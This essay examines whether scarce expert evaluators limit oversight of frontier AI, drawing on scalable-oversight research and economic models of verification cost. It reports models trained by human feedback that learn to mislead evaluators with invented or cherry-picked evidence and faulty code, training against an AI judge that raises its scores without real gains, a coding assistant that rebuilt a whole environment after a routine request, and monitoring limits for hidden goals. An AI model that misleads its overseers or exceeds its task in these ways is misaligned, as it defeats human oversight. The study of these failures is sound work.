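# The slow supply of expert human evaluators as a limit on frontier AI oversight

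## What expert evaluators do in the oversight of AI

An expert evaluator is a person who judges an AI system's output in a field they know professionally. AI developers and governments rely on expert evaluators because frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, now produce medical advice, legal drafts, scientific analyses and computer code that an untrained reader cannot check. Their work is part of oversight, which means checking an AI system's behavior closely enough to correct it during training, before release and in use. Experts take years to train, while developers release new frontier models within weeks of one another. Researchers disagree about whether the supply of experts is what limits oversight.

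### One answer and three readers

An invented case shows what expertise adds. At nine in the morning, a 58-year-old man writes to a chatbot about a tightness across his chest at eleven the night before. It lasted twenty minutes and eased after he used his brother's nitroglycerin spray. He feels fine now. A nurse at a walk-in clinic has just recorded an electrocardiogram (ECG), and he uploads the tracing, on which the machine has printed "nonspecific T-wave changes". The chatbot's reply is friendly and well organised. It includes claims that relief from the spray makes a heart attack unlikely and that the ECG is reassuring, a recommendation to book an exercise stress test within two weeks, and a warning to call an ambulance if the pain returns.

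A layperson can tell whether a medical answer is clear and polite, addresses the question and includes a warning, but may not be able to tell whether it is accurate. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 300 non-experts medical answers from doctors and from a language model. The participants could not effectively tell them apart, and they thought the model's answers were as valid as the doctors' even where physicians had marked the accuracy as low. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of an experiment from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that AI explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong, while physicians' accuracy held steady.

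A general doctor would object to the chatbot's two-week timeframe, which is wrong whether the ECG is normal or abnormal. NICE's *Recent-onset chest pain of suspected cardiac origin* (2010), a guideline from the body that advises England's health service, tells clinicians not to diagnose from a patient's response to nitroglycerin and not to rule out an acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart) because an ECG is normal. Pain that lasts more than 15 minutes is one of the warning signs. A patient whose pain occurred within the past 12 hours and has gone needs emergency referral if the ECG is abnormal, and same-day assessment even if it is normal.

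A cardiologist would also object to the stress test. The T waves in two of the chest leads rise and then dip below the line, although the patient has no pain. This is Wellens' pattern, a sign that the main artery to the front of the heart is nearly blocked. Exercise could bring on the heart attack the test is meant to help prevent. *Wellens Syndrome Corollaries*, a series of patient cases, describes the waves as subtle and hard to detect, and general doctors do miss them. In *How Well Do We Know Wellens?*, Sam, Jafri and colleagues (2022) report on a 77-year-old woman whose family doctor recorded nonspecific T-wave changes and ordered a stress test. A month later, an ultrasound scan just before the test showed that part of her heart muscle was not moving. Staff called off the test and found the pattern when they looked again at the old ECG, and the artery turned out to be 99% blocked.

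We can't estimate how often this happens from one case report. In a clinic, it might be enough for the general doctor to catch the delay, since the hospital would then take over, but it is not enough when grading a chatbot. A general doctor who marks down the delay but passes the stress test has approved the more dangerous half of the advice, and a developer who trains on that grade will get a chatbot that gives more of that advice.

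### Where expert judgement enters

Such verdicts affect a model most directly during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers or pick the better of two. Developers use the ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what the raters would approve of. The original model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025) treats this as a form of expert evaluation that acts on the model directly.

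Experts can also write down their standards in advance as a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer, each with a point value. For the man with chest pain, a cardiologist might award five points for sending him to hospital at once and two for explaining that relief from the spray does not establish the cause of the pain, and deduct eight for recommending a stress test. Other people can then apply the rubric, and so can an AI judge, a model that grades AI output. HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations, works this way. Garcia and colleagues note that on some narrow tasks in radiology, AI judges agree with expert readers about as closely as those readers agree with one another.

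A rubric covers only the mistakes its writer thought of, and it becomes less reliable as a model trains against it. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained models against an AI judge that stood in for an expert, which was itself a more capable AI model. At first the judge's and the expert's scores rose together. Within a few hundred training steps, the expert's scores began to fall because the model had found ways to raise the judge's scores that the expert did not value. The researchers then had to collect new expert feedback and correct the judge. After the first correction, updated rubrics brought little further improvement.

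Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with reference answers, need experts when they are created. MedQA, for instance, takes its multiple-choice questions from medical board exams. A computer can mark the answers, but several OpenAI models already score above 95%. Researchers have also found that models with high scores on such exams can still struggle with more complex clinical scenarios. Open-ended tasks are closer to practice and usually need an expert to read the answers. For example, seven radiologists used a six-category rubric to compare reports by Med-Gemini, a family of medical models from Google, with the original reports. Each of their verdicts is an expert label, an expert's decision on one item that serves as the reference for what is correct. Experts also disagree, so a careful evaluation needs several of them for each item. In a study that Garcia and colleagues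 cite, readers judged whether the patient's record supported each sentence in a summary of a hospital stay. They agreed on 85% of the sentences in AI-written summaries and 67% of those in summaries written by people.

Specialists also test models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 and found that it was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step cyber-attack simulations from start to finish. Someone who knows how real attacks work has to design such a simulation and decide whether a failed run reflects a weakness in the model or a fault in the test.

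Once a model is in use, a doctor may read its draft letter before the patient does, or a programmer may review its changes to a program, judging whether the code works and whether it opens a security hole. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision, describes automated filters that flag suspicious actions by an AI system, which a person then confirms before anything damaging happens. That person may not know the code. Nearly everything on the screen will be harmless, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare exception. Investigators also need expert knowledge after an incident. If the man in the invented case had collapsed on the treadmill, only somebody who could read his ECG could have said what was wrong with the chatbot's advice.

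The same few people often do several of these jobs. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) followed a university team for twelve weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teachers. Consultants from the university's teaching centre wrote model conversations for training, helped draft the grading criteria and reviewed the chatbot's output. They grew tired of the repetitive parts. When their contributions ran short, the developers generated more training data and used their own scores and an AI judge's alongside the experts'. The study covered only one small project, whose experts worked nearby.

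### Scalable oversight

Researchers have treated the limits of human checking as a technical problem for about ten years. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) called the problem scalable oversight and illustrated it with a cleaning robot. The ideal measure of the robot's work is how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. The user is able to judge this but lacks the time to do it for every training example, so the designers rely on signs that are quick to check, such as visible dirt, and a robot that learns from visible dirt may learn to hide it. The paper suggested making better use of a "limited oversight budget" by showing the robot its true score on a small share of its attempts, perhaps 10% in a first experiment, and letting it learn which of the quick signs predict that score.

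Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, were more concerned with supervisors who lack the relevant knowledge. They described the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Scalable oversight now refers to the methods meant to keep human supervision reliable as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors.

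To study this before such systems existed, Bowman and colleagues used sandwiching, a method proposed by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The experimenters choose a task on which the model is more capable than an ordinary person but less capable than a specialist. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts mark the result only at the end. Cotra's example was whether people with no clinical training could get a model to give only appropriate medical advice without asking a clinician or opening a textbook. The first trial was simpler and used multiple-choice questions, with existing answer keys in place of the experts. People who could question an unreliable AI assistant beat the assistant's own score by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided score by up to 36. The trial was small, with 100 questions and four participants' results for each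 of two tasks.

The design is still in use. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts direct a model that writes software, with the aim of getting results close to those of expert supervision. So even research on overseeing AI without experts uses experts, or answers they have already supplied, to check whether a method worked.

The definition of scalable oversight still covers both a shortage of time and a shortage of knowledge. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of judging complex behaviour as separate origins of the problem. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argued that researchers pay too much attention to actions no human could understand. In the more central case, a person could understand any one action given enough time, but nobody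 has that much time for each of the many actions an AI system takes. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, also separates the two shortages, listing "limited attention and throughput" and "expertise-limited verification" among five bottlenecks in human supervision. Both may get worse together. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, observe that evaluators face longer and more complex outputs with every new generation of models, while oversight still "bottoms out in human judgement".

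### Binding constraints

To say that experts are scarce is not yet to say that more of them would help. A binding constraint is the input whose increase would improve the result when more of the other inputs would not. Suppose a clinic has ten scanners and one radiologist. Each scanner can produce 20 scans a day, and a radiologist can read 50. The number of finished reports is whichever of the two totals is smaller:

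reports per day = min(20 × scanners, 50 × radiologists)

The clinic can make 200 scans but finishes only 50 reports. An eleventh scanner would add 20 scans that nobody reads. A second radiologist would double the number of reports, and so would software that let the first read twice as fast without making more mistakes. Four radiologists would finish 200 reports, and a fifth would have nothing to read until the clinic bought another scanner.

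Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, applied this reasoning to poor countries with long lists of possible reforms. They assign each obstacle a number, λ, for the direct gain from easing it slightly. An obstacle with a λ of zero does not bind, however bad it looks. For example, very high taxes on foreign borrowing may do almost no harm to growth in a country where few firms want to invest anyway. They add that easing one obstacle can make another matter more or less, which the clinic example leaves out. The same is likely in oversight, where a better technique may change how many experts a task needs.

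### Three meanings of a shortage

People who say AI oversight is short of experts may mean that too few people are qualified, that qualified people have too little time, or that one narrow specialty has too few members, and these problems have quite different remedies.

A developer can run short of experts' time even when there are enough experts. In Ye and Benton's experiments, training a model directly on the expert's grades took on the order of 100,000 graded answers. If a cardiologist needed ten minutes for each, the job would take about 16,700 hours. Ten cardiologists could do it in roughly a year of full-time work, or a thousand could do it in two working days each. A country with several thousand cardiologists has enough qualified people, but they may not have enough free hours because they have patients to see. Better pay or an agreement with their hospitals could fix that within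 months. Shlegeris distinguishes oversight that yields too few labels for the budget from oversight whose labels arrive too late. A developer with plenty of expert help over a year can still run short in the two weeks before a release.

A shortage of qualified people is harder to fix. It means that experts would not offer enough hours at any reasonable price, or that hiring them would, for instance, leave patients without doctors. Higher pay can move people from one job to another, but the total grows only through schooling and supervised practice, which take years.

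The size of a profession also doesn't show whether enough of its members know a particular subject. A developer could hire many general doctors and still have nobody who reliably spots Wellens' pattern. Most cardiologists would be similarly unreliable at recognizing a rare inherited disorder of heart rhythm. Admitting more medical students or spending more on ordinary reviewers would do little about this in the short run. A developer has to find the people who know the subject, or find a way to get more evaluation out of a small amount of their time.

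Oversight of frontier models could improve with more experts, better techniques for using the judgement of those already available, or more model access, time and money for evaluators. One argument for better techniques comes from *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which holds that human approval does not show that work is correct on tasks that are hard to supervise. If so, adding more people to approve the work might change little. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, which covers the related matter of automating AI alignment research, attributes the obstacles to structural barriers rather than a lack of capability. The most useful change may vary from case to case. For example, a shortage of cardiologists may delay a test of cardiology advice, while a fully staffed team of security specialists may still need access to the model.

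## The case that the supply of experts is the limit

The argument that the supply of experts limits AI oversight depends on four premises: judging advanced AI output takes experts, experts take years to train, the need for their judgement grows with AI output, and nothing else replaces that judgement well enough. Any of these premises could be false, but if all four hold, there will eventually be more AI output than experts can check, and better techniques or bigger budgets can only delay that.

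### What would prove the premises wrong

Experts are necessary if nobody else can detect mistakes in advanced work. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theory of how companies will buy and combine AI services, argues that in knowledge-intensive work a customer may not be able to tell whether a result is correct, even after using it. The man with chest pain whose chatbot recommended a stress test is one such customer. The premise would fail if non-experts with good tools reached the same verdicts as experts on hard cases, especially on answers that are fluent but wrong. In some fields they already can. For example, anyone can run a proof checker, a program that tests each step of a formal mathematical proof. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but that is much less work than checking the proof by hand.

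The premise about training would be false if people with a few months' preparation gave the same verdicts as established specialists on cases new to both. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release, suggests that practice with AI could compress years of work experience into months, but cites no trial of this.

The growth in demand is easiest to see where every item needs a check. Suppose a laboratory has $10,000, an AI system proposes candidate drugs at $1 each, and a chemist's assessment costs $99. The laboratory can process 100 candidates. Free proposals would raise that to 101, while halving the cost of an assessment would raise it to 198. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of discovery by AI, finds more generally that the capacity to check limits the pace of discovery when checking costs far more than generating. This rule no longer holds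 in general when a system ranks its candidates and sends only the best for checking, because the outcome then depends on how good the ranking is.

But a developer can evaluate a model from a sample of its answers. Estimating an error rate of around 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 expert verdicts on randomly chosen answers, whether the model goes on to give a million answers or a billion. Demand for experts grows instead because models take on more kinds of task, each of which needs its own sample, and because the worst failures are rare. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers, experts would have to read about 30,000. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) separates the checks a reader can make from a skim from those that require working through an argument's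 logic, and points out that every later reader has to repeat the harder checks. The premise that expert supply limits oversight would be false if models' output and range kept growing while expert hours stayed flat and the quality of oversight did not fall.

Substitutes for experts are already cheap. *VeriHarness* (2026), a system in which AI models check work on long tasks, costs $1.44 a task with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The price of one hour with a $300-an-hour specialist would cover more than 75 checks with Opus 4.8. The system compares ten attempts at the same task, but when all ten contain the same mistake, the component meant to challenge the consensus sometimes confirms the mistake.

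*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tests a different substitute, labels from real-world outcomes. In a deliberately tiny system, AI verifiers broke down when another model optimised against them, and labels from real outcomes repaired the damage. The paper presents the extension to open-ended reasoning as a conjecture. The premise that nothing replaces experts would be false if a substitute of either kind caught the mistakes experts catch, including those that models share. Real outcomes can't do this when they arrive too late. For example, a heart attack on the treadmill would show that the stress test was bad advice, but only after the patient had been harmed.

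Even if all four premises are true, they don't show that oversight is short of experts today. They concern whether demand for experts grows faster than supply, and fast-growing demand can take years to catch up with a large supply.

### Two cost curves

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give the argument its fullest formal statement in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI systems that act with broad autonomy across many tasks. The economists model the whole economy, of which evaluating frontier models is a small part. For each task, they consider what it costs an AI agent to do the work and what it costs a person to check whether the agent did it well.

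The cost to automate a task is

c_A = H / (K × (A + P))

H reflects how many variables the task depends on, K is computing power, A is public knowledge, and P is private knowledge such as a firm's records of past cases. Doubling the computing power halves the cost, c_A, of every task. Agents take over a task once c_A drops below the wage of the person who would otherwise do it, so with enough computing power they take over every task.

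The cost to verify is

c_H = w(S) × t / S

S is the checker's accumulated experience, w is the hourly wage for that experience, and t is the time until the true outcome is known. That time is milliseconds for a program that fails to compile and years for an investment in a start-up. The time t is divided by S because an experienced checker can predict how a case will turn out without waiting for it, but experience also raises w.

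Suppose it takes ten hours for the truth about a piece of work to become clear. A generalist who earns $50 an hour and has an S of 1 costs 50 × 10 / 1 = $500. A specialist with an S of 4 needs the equivalent of two and a half hours but earns $300 an hour, and so costs 300 × 10 / 4 = $750. The specialist is faster but costs more, because they have four times the experience and six times the pay. At $200 an hour, the specialist would cost the same as the generalist. Catalini and colleagues call this "verification cost disease" and expect it in the most demanding fields, where the best checkers are scarce.

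The budget B is the most that a firm will pay for a check. If B is $600, the firm in the example can afford the generalist but not the specialist. The formula treats the two checks as the same product, which they may not be. If the work being checked is advice based on an ECG that shows Wellens' pattern, the firm could easily pay the generalist $500 for a wrong verdict.

The number of experts does not appear in the formula. A shortage of cardiologists affects it through w, because scarce experts can charge more. Training more cardiologists would lower w and make more checks affordable, but so would raising B or using tools that shorten t by revealing mistakes sooner. Catalini and colleagues recommend all three. Their model therefore gives more support to the claim that checking is the bottleneck than to the narrower claim that the supply of experts is.

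### The measurability gap

Comparing the two costs sorts tasks into four groups. The numbers below are for an invented economy of 100 tasks, and the group names come from the paper.

| | Checking costs less than B | Checking costs more than B |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheaper to automate than to pay a person** | 35 tasks (safe industrial zone) | 35 tasks (runaway risk zone) |
| **Cheaper to pay a person** | 15 tasks (human artisan zone) | 15 tasks (pure tacit zone) |

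Agents can do 70 of these tasks at a profit, and people can afford to check 50. Catalini and colleagues call this difference of 20 percentage points the measurability gap. They acknowledge that it understates the danger, because it subtracts the 15 tasks that people can afford to check but agents can't yet do profitably from the 35 that agents can do profitably but nobody can afford to check.

They expect the gap to widen because computing power grows with investment, while experience grows only with practice. They also expect AI to reduce the supply of experience by taking over the work that beginners learn from (the "missing junior loop") and by learning from experts' corrections how to replace the experts (the "codifier's curse").

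### Why firms would skip the check

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to respond to a shortage of checkers by using AI without the check, since in most markets nothing obliges them to wait for it. On this view, the shortage would not slow the spread of AI the way a shortage of building inspectors delays the opening of new buildings.

Suppose an agent does for $5 what an employee does for $200, and a proper check costs $750. Keeping the employee is cheaper than using the agent with the check, but a firm that skips the check saves $195 a task. If one task in 100 goes wrong and does $30,000 of damage, the expected harm is $300 a task, which is more than the saving, so society loses. But if the firm has to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is $30 a task, and it still gains $165.

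In the model, a firm's verification budget depends on how much of the harm it has to pay for, and falls to the minimum as that share approaches zero. The resulting harm is

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

where L is the amount of work agents do, s is the share of it that people can reliably check, and τ is how closely the agents follow human intentions, from 0 to 1. With 1,000 units of work, 60% of it checked and a τ of 0.9, X is 40 units. The authors call this a "Trojan Horse" because the faulty work passes every automatic test and counts as output until its faults come to light. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* (2026), describes the same thing in software, where AI produces more code than anyone can review and often "the code ships anyway".

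In this model, firms do hire experts where failure is expensive for them, as in health care, finance and defence, but even there people can check only samples as the volume of work rises. In an opinion article for Herald Business, Catalini gives the example of an AI coding assistant at Amazon Web Services that was asked for a routine change but tore down and rebuilt a whole software environment. Engineers needed hours to recover. Amazon now requires a senior engineer to approve AI-generated code from junior and mid-level staff before it goes into use. This fits the model, which predicts more checking when a firm bears much of the cost of failure itself, as Amazon did.

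The same article compares this to weaving, citing research by the economist James Bessen. When Massachusetts mills in the 1840s gave each weaver a third loom, managers had to slow the machines by 15%, and the weavers needed a year of training before the machines could return to full speed. This fits the claim that human attention can limit a machine, but the mill owners had a reason to slow down, since they would have paid for any ruined cloth. By the early 1900s, better machines and more than three times the spending on training had helped a typical weaver watch 18 automatic looms. MIT Sloan's press release describes the time a person needs to check AI work as "fixed by biology", which is hard to reconcile with this history.

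Even if a shortage of expert evaluators limits oversight, a developer might still release a frontier model on schedule after a less thorough evaluation. On-time releases are therefore not evidence that evaluators are plentiful.

### Objections and replies

Catalini and colleagues estimate none of their parameters. They take wages, budgets and the growth of computing power as given and draw their graphs with illustrative values. One of their main results can change direction depending on how pay changes with experience. In the core model the wage is fixed, so experience makes checking cheaper and more tasks become affordable to check. In a later section pay rises faster than experience, which makes checking more expensive and reduces the number of affordable tasks. Without data on pay and checking speed, nobody can tell from the model whether more experienced checkers would narrow the gap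 or widen it. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the paper's ideas seriously in his newsletter *Import AI 447* (2026), but suspected that the equations were there more "for the performance of theory" than to support the argument.

The cost formula also multiplies a wage by a waiting time. Suppose an investment's outcome takes five years, or about 10,000 working hours, to become clear. At the wage of the specialist in the earlier example, the formula puts the cost of checking it at 300 × 10,000 / 4 = $750,000, even if reading the documents takes only 20 hours, which would cost $6,000. The paper justifies this by treating t as the time the checker is liable for an undiscovered mistake, and the fee as payment for carrying that risk. Checkers do charge for risk, but an insurer would base the charge on the chance and size of a loss. A partner in an investment firm can also be responsible for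 30 companies at once, and under the formula the same five years would be billed 30 times.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) offers an alternative model in which the cost of checking depends on effort. A worker who delegates a task pays for the AI and their chosen level of checking, and redoes the task when the check finds an error. If the AI costs $5, a check that catches 80% of errors costs $60, the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and redoing the task costs $200, then the expected total is 5 + 60 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 200 = $81. Waiting time does not affect this total. A small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can make the worker switch abruptly from checked to unchecked delegation, so the model also allows for the behavior that Catalini and colleagues fear, without the questionable formula.

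Another difficulty is that part of Catalini and colleagues' conclusion, that verification depends on people, is true by definition. They count a check as human verification only while nobody can reduce it to a measurement. Once a program can do it, as when software runs a standard test on new code, they reclassify it as automated work. If software took over 900 of a hospital's 1,000 kinds of check, verification would still depend on people under their model, because the word would now cover only the other 100. Evidence is needed on how many checks remain and how many hours they take. *Redrawing the AI Map* suggests one way to find out, which is to see whether the bottleneck eases as checking tools improve, as it should if checking is hard only because nobody has invested in those tools.

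Catalini and colleagues disagree on the same issue with Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale. In Restrepo's model, AGI ends up doing all the work that is essential to growth. Output then grows with computing power, and labour's share of income approaches zero. Catalini and colleagues reply that adding agents without adding oversight produces hidden losses, so the economy would still need people to direct and check the agents. That holds only if computers can't learn to check reliably. Catalini and colleagues argue that an AI checker tends to share the blind spots of the AI it checks, and the mistakes that survive in *VeriHarness* are evidence of this. But they assume that the resulting penalty is large and do not measure it.

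*Theory Slop*, a critical blog post written with the help of AI, asks why a system as capable as the paper describes would need human checkers. The paper answers that a very capable agent isn't necessarily trustworthy. It can still pursue a target that is easy to measure instead of what people wanted, and greater ability makes it better at doing so. The post also objects that doctors, lawyers and engineers could lose their licences for passing on unchecked work. The paper largely agrees, since it predicts that firms will pay for experts where liability is high, but the two disagree about how much of the economy such rules cover.

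Catalini himself doesn't expect human judgement to stay out of machines' reach for long. In Farsight's interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, he called verification "the final bottleneck" for many tasks, but dismissed appeals to taste and judgement as "mostly cope" and predicted that machines would match human intuition about the unknown in less than a decade. He proposes augmenting people, at first with tools that condense an agent's behavior into a few signals, like the instruments in a cockpit. When the interviewer asked whether such tools would also need checking, Catalini agreed that they bring new risks and said that firms should have to report those risks and pay for them. On this account, experts are scarce during a transition, which may be short.

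### The outside reference

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, make the more durable claim that some human judgement is structurally necessary however capable AI becomes. They argue that a monitor that reads only an AI system's own record can't always tell whether the system is still pursuing the goal it received. If the system keeps to its goal in one run and drifts from it in another, but both runs leave identical records, the monitor has to give both the same verdict and will be wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

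Li and colleagues use a bibliography as their example. An entry with an author, title, journal and year looks the same on the page whether or not the paper exists, and only a search of the literature can show whether it does. They call the point where such outside information or judgement enters a system an anchor. Their proof shows that a monitor sometimes needs information from outside the record, but not that an expert, or any person, must supply it. A program can search a library catalogue, for example.

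The more reliable each step of a task is, the further apart checks can be. If each step is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier ones were, then L steps in a row are all correct with probability at least p^L. If each stretch between checks must have at least an even chance of being free of errors, it can be 13 steps long when p is 0.95, 68 when p is 0.99 and 692 when p is 0.999. A run of 10,000 steps would then need 770, 148 or 15 checks. Greater reliability can therefore reduce the demand for checking even as the amount of work grows, which counts against the premise that demand rises with output. Longer tasks and stricter requirements increase the demand.

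The case for requiring humans starts with authority. Li and colleagues limit their argument to AI systems that serve human purposes, and hold that only people or institutions may set or revise those systems' goals. Machines can take over execution and routine checking. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discounted fare, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a tribunal rejected the argument. This part of the case concerns who should decide and who must answer for the result, so better AI would not overturn it.

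Needing experts does not mean they are scarce. Companies need directors to approve their accounts, but that doesn't show a shortage of directors. Setting the goals for a model may take a few people a few weeks. Demand is heavier where the rules require a qualified person to answer for each decision, as in medical sign-off. A doctor who needs six minutes to review an AI-drafted diagnosis can sign 80 in an eight-hour day, so a hospital that produces 800 a day needs ten doctors for this work. If it has only two, diagnoses will pile up or be signed without being read properly. Li and colleagues insist that signers need evidence, time and the power to refuse, and even that may not be enough. They cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

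## The case that techniques are the limit

People who think techniques are the limit expect that many failures of oversight would remain even if every AI laboratory could consult as many experts as it wanted, in any field, for free. They expect this because experts tend to miss the same mistakes as one another.

### What unlimited experts would fix

Much would improve at once. A cardiologist could read every answer about chest pain, so the developer in the invented case would learn that its chatbot was recommending a stress test to a man with Wellens' pattern. Reviewers could spend hours on each item and stop when they got tired. They would also find rare failures, because they could read the tens of thousands of answers it takes to find one.

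Disagreements between experts would also matter less. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level mathematics, several graders independently marked the same AI-written proofs from 0 to 3. Pairs of graders gave identical marks in 56.2% of comparisons and marks within one point in 89.6%. The average of a hundred graders' marks would be much steadier than one grader's mark.

But averaging removes only the mistakes that differ from one expert to the next. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI judge's verdicts on teaching videos, then had experts review the verdicts. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct verdicts. If each expert had an independent 44% chance of noticing any given error, a panel of 100 would raise about 44 objections to a wrong verdict and about 10 to a correct one. The panel could then reject every verdict that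 drew at least 27 objections and almost never be wrong. But the 44% could also mean that every expert notices the same 44% of the errors and misses the rest, in which case a panel of 100 would catch no more errors than one expert.

Real errors probably fall somewhere between these extremes. The case for techniques depends on how many of them are close to the second.

### Why some errors get past everyone

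*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the AI Security Institute, argues that shared mistakes will be a serious problem when AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some AI developers hope to use agents this way. The agents would help produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not covertly pursuing a goal of its own. The paper assumes that the agents are honest and examines what happens if they make mistakes that nobody notices.

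The paper is about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a model's behavior in the world. Its historical example is the aether, a medium for light waves that most 19th-century physicists believed in. Consulting more physicists in 1880 would only have produced a larger majority for the aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 corrected the error. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake in a safety assessment, because it might come to light only after a developer has released a dangerous model.

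People make such mistakes without AI. The paper gives four main reasons to expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. The first is that models are trained on human approval. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 90. Training removes 80 of the noticeable errors and none of the others. The model now makes 20 errors, and reviewers notice only half of them. Even ten times as many reviewers would miss the other ten if they had the same blind spots.

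Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this effect in an early, small-scale experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on signals that imitated human approval. They gave 35 freelance workers three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage of text, and ten students ten minutes to judge each computer program. After training, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, though it was hardly more correct. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

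These evaluators were not professionals and had little time. The reference answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people could judge the answers properly when they had longer. The experiment is good evidence that training exploits weak reviewing, but it doesn't show that unlimited experts with unlimited time would have the same trouble.

AI errors may also differ from the ones reviewers have learned to look for. In the paper's hypothetical example, an agent writes a test for hidden goals and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

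Invented references are a real example. Ansari (2026) analysed 100 fabricated citations in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*. They came from 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. One citation listed its author as "Firstname Lastname", and others linked to a different paper. GPTZero, an AI-detection company, found the citations with an automated search, then had people confirm them. The data cover only accepted papers, so they don't show how many fabrications the reviewers caught.

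The reviewers could have found these errors, but probably few of them looked. When ten experts assessed AI answers to scholarly questions for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), only one set out to check the citations. A program that looks up every reference would help more here than a sixth reviewer, though it would not solve the problem completely. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations and tested whether AI could detect such errors in legal briefs. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors they had planted, but it raised so many false alarms that its F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, was only 55.0%.

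AI systems may also produce arguments that no human can follow, and more experts would not help with those. Mathematics is a natural place to look for early signs, and so far expert attention has worked there. In February 2026, OpenAI entered First Proof, a challenge with ten research-level problems. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company first thought its proof of the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. For the next round, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the proofs. Johnson (2026) reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of the ten problems received at least one correct solution from the four AI systems that took part. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told her that "it's actually quite a lot of effort to convince yourself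 it's right", a difficulty that unlimited experts would have time to overcome.

The last of the four reasons is that AI systems with the same training make the same mistakes. The paper gives the example of ten AI-written studies that all suggest a new model is safe. Suppose the chance that the model has a hidden goal is 50% before anyone reads them, and each study halves the odds. If the studies are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, which would make the studies worthless, the chance is about 5%, fifty times higher. A reader who checked every study and found no mistakes could still be far too confident that the model is safe.

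There is good evidence that models share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

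Human experts' judgments seem to overlap less than models' do, at least in some work. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) asked models and experts to name the limitations of published cancer studies. The models tended to name the same limitations, while the experts named different, complementary ones, so a second expert was useful in that task.

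The paper also mentions that AI can produce more research than people can read, a problem that unlimited experts would ease. It considers choosing and training reviewers more carefully, giving them better software and structuring their deliberation, and judges all of this "likely to be insufficient". It expresses little more confidence in existing methods of scalable oversight, such as debates between AI systems, because they have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. The paper therefore claims that better techniques are necessary, but doesn't claim that anyone has them yet. It also acknowledges that many errors today's models make are fairly easy to catch.

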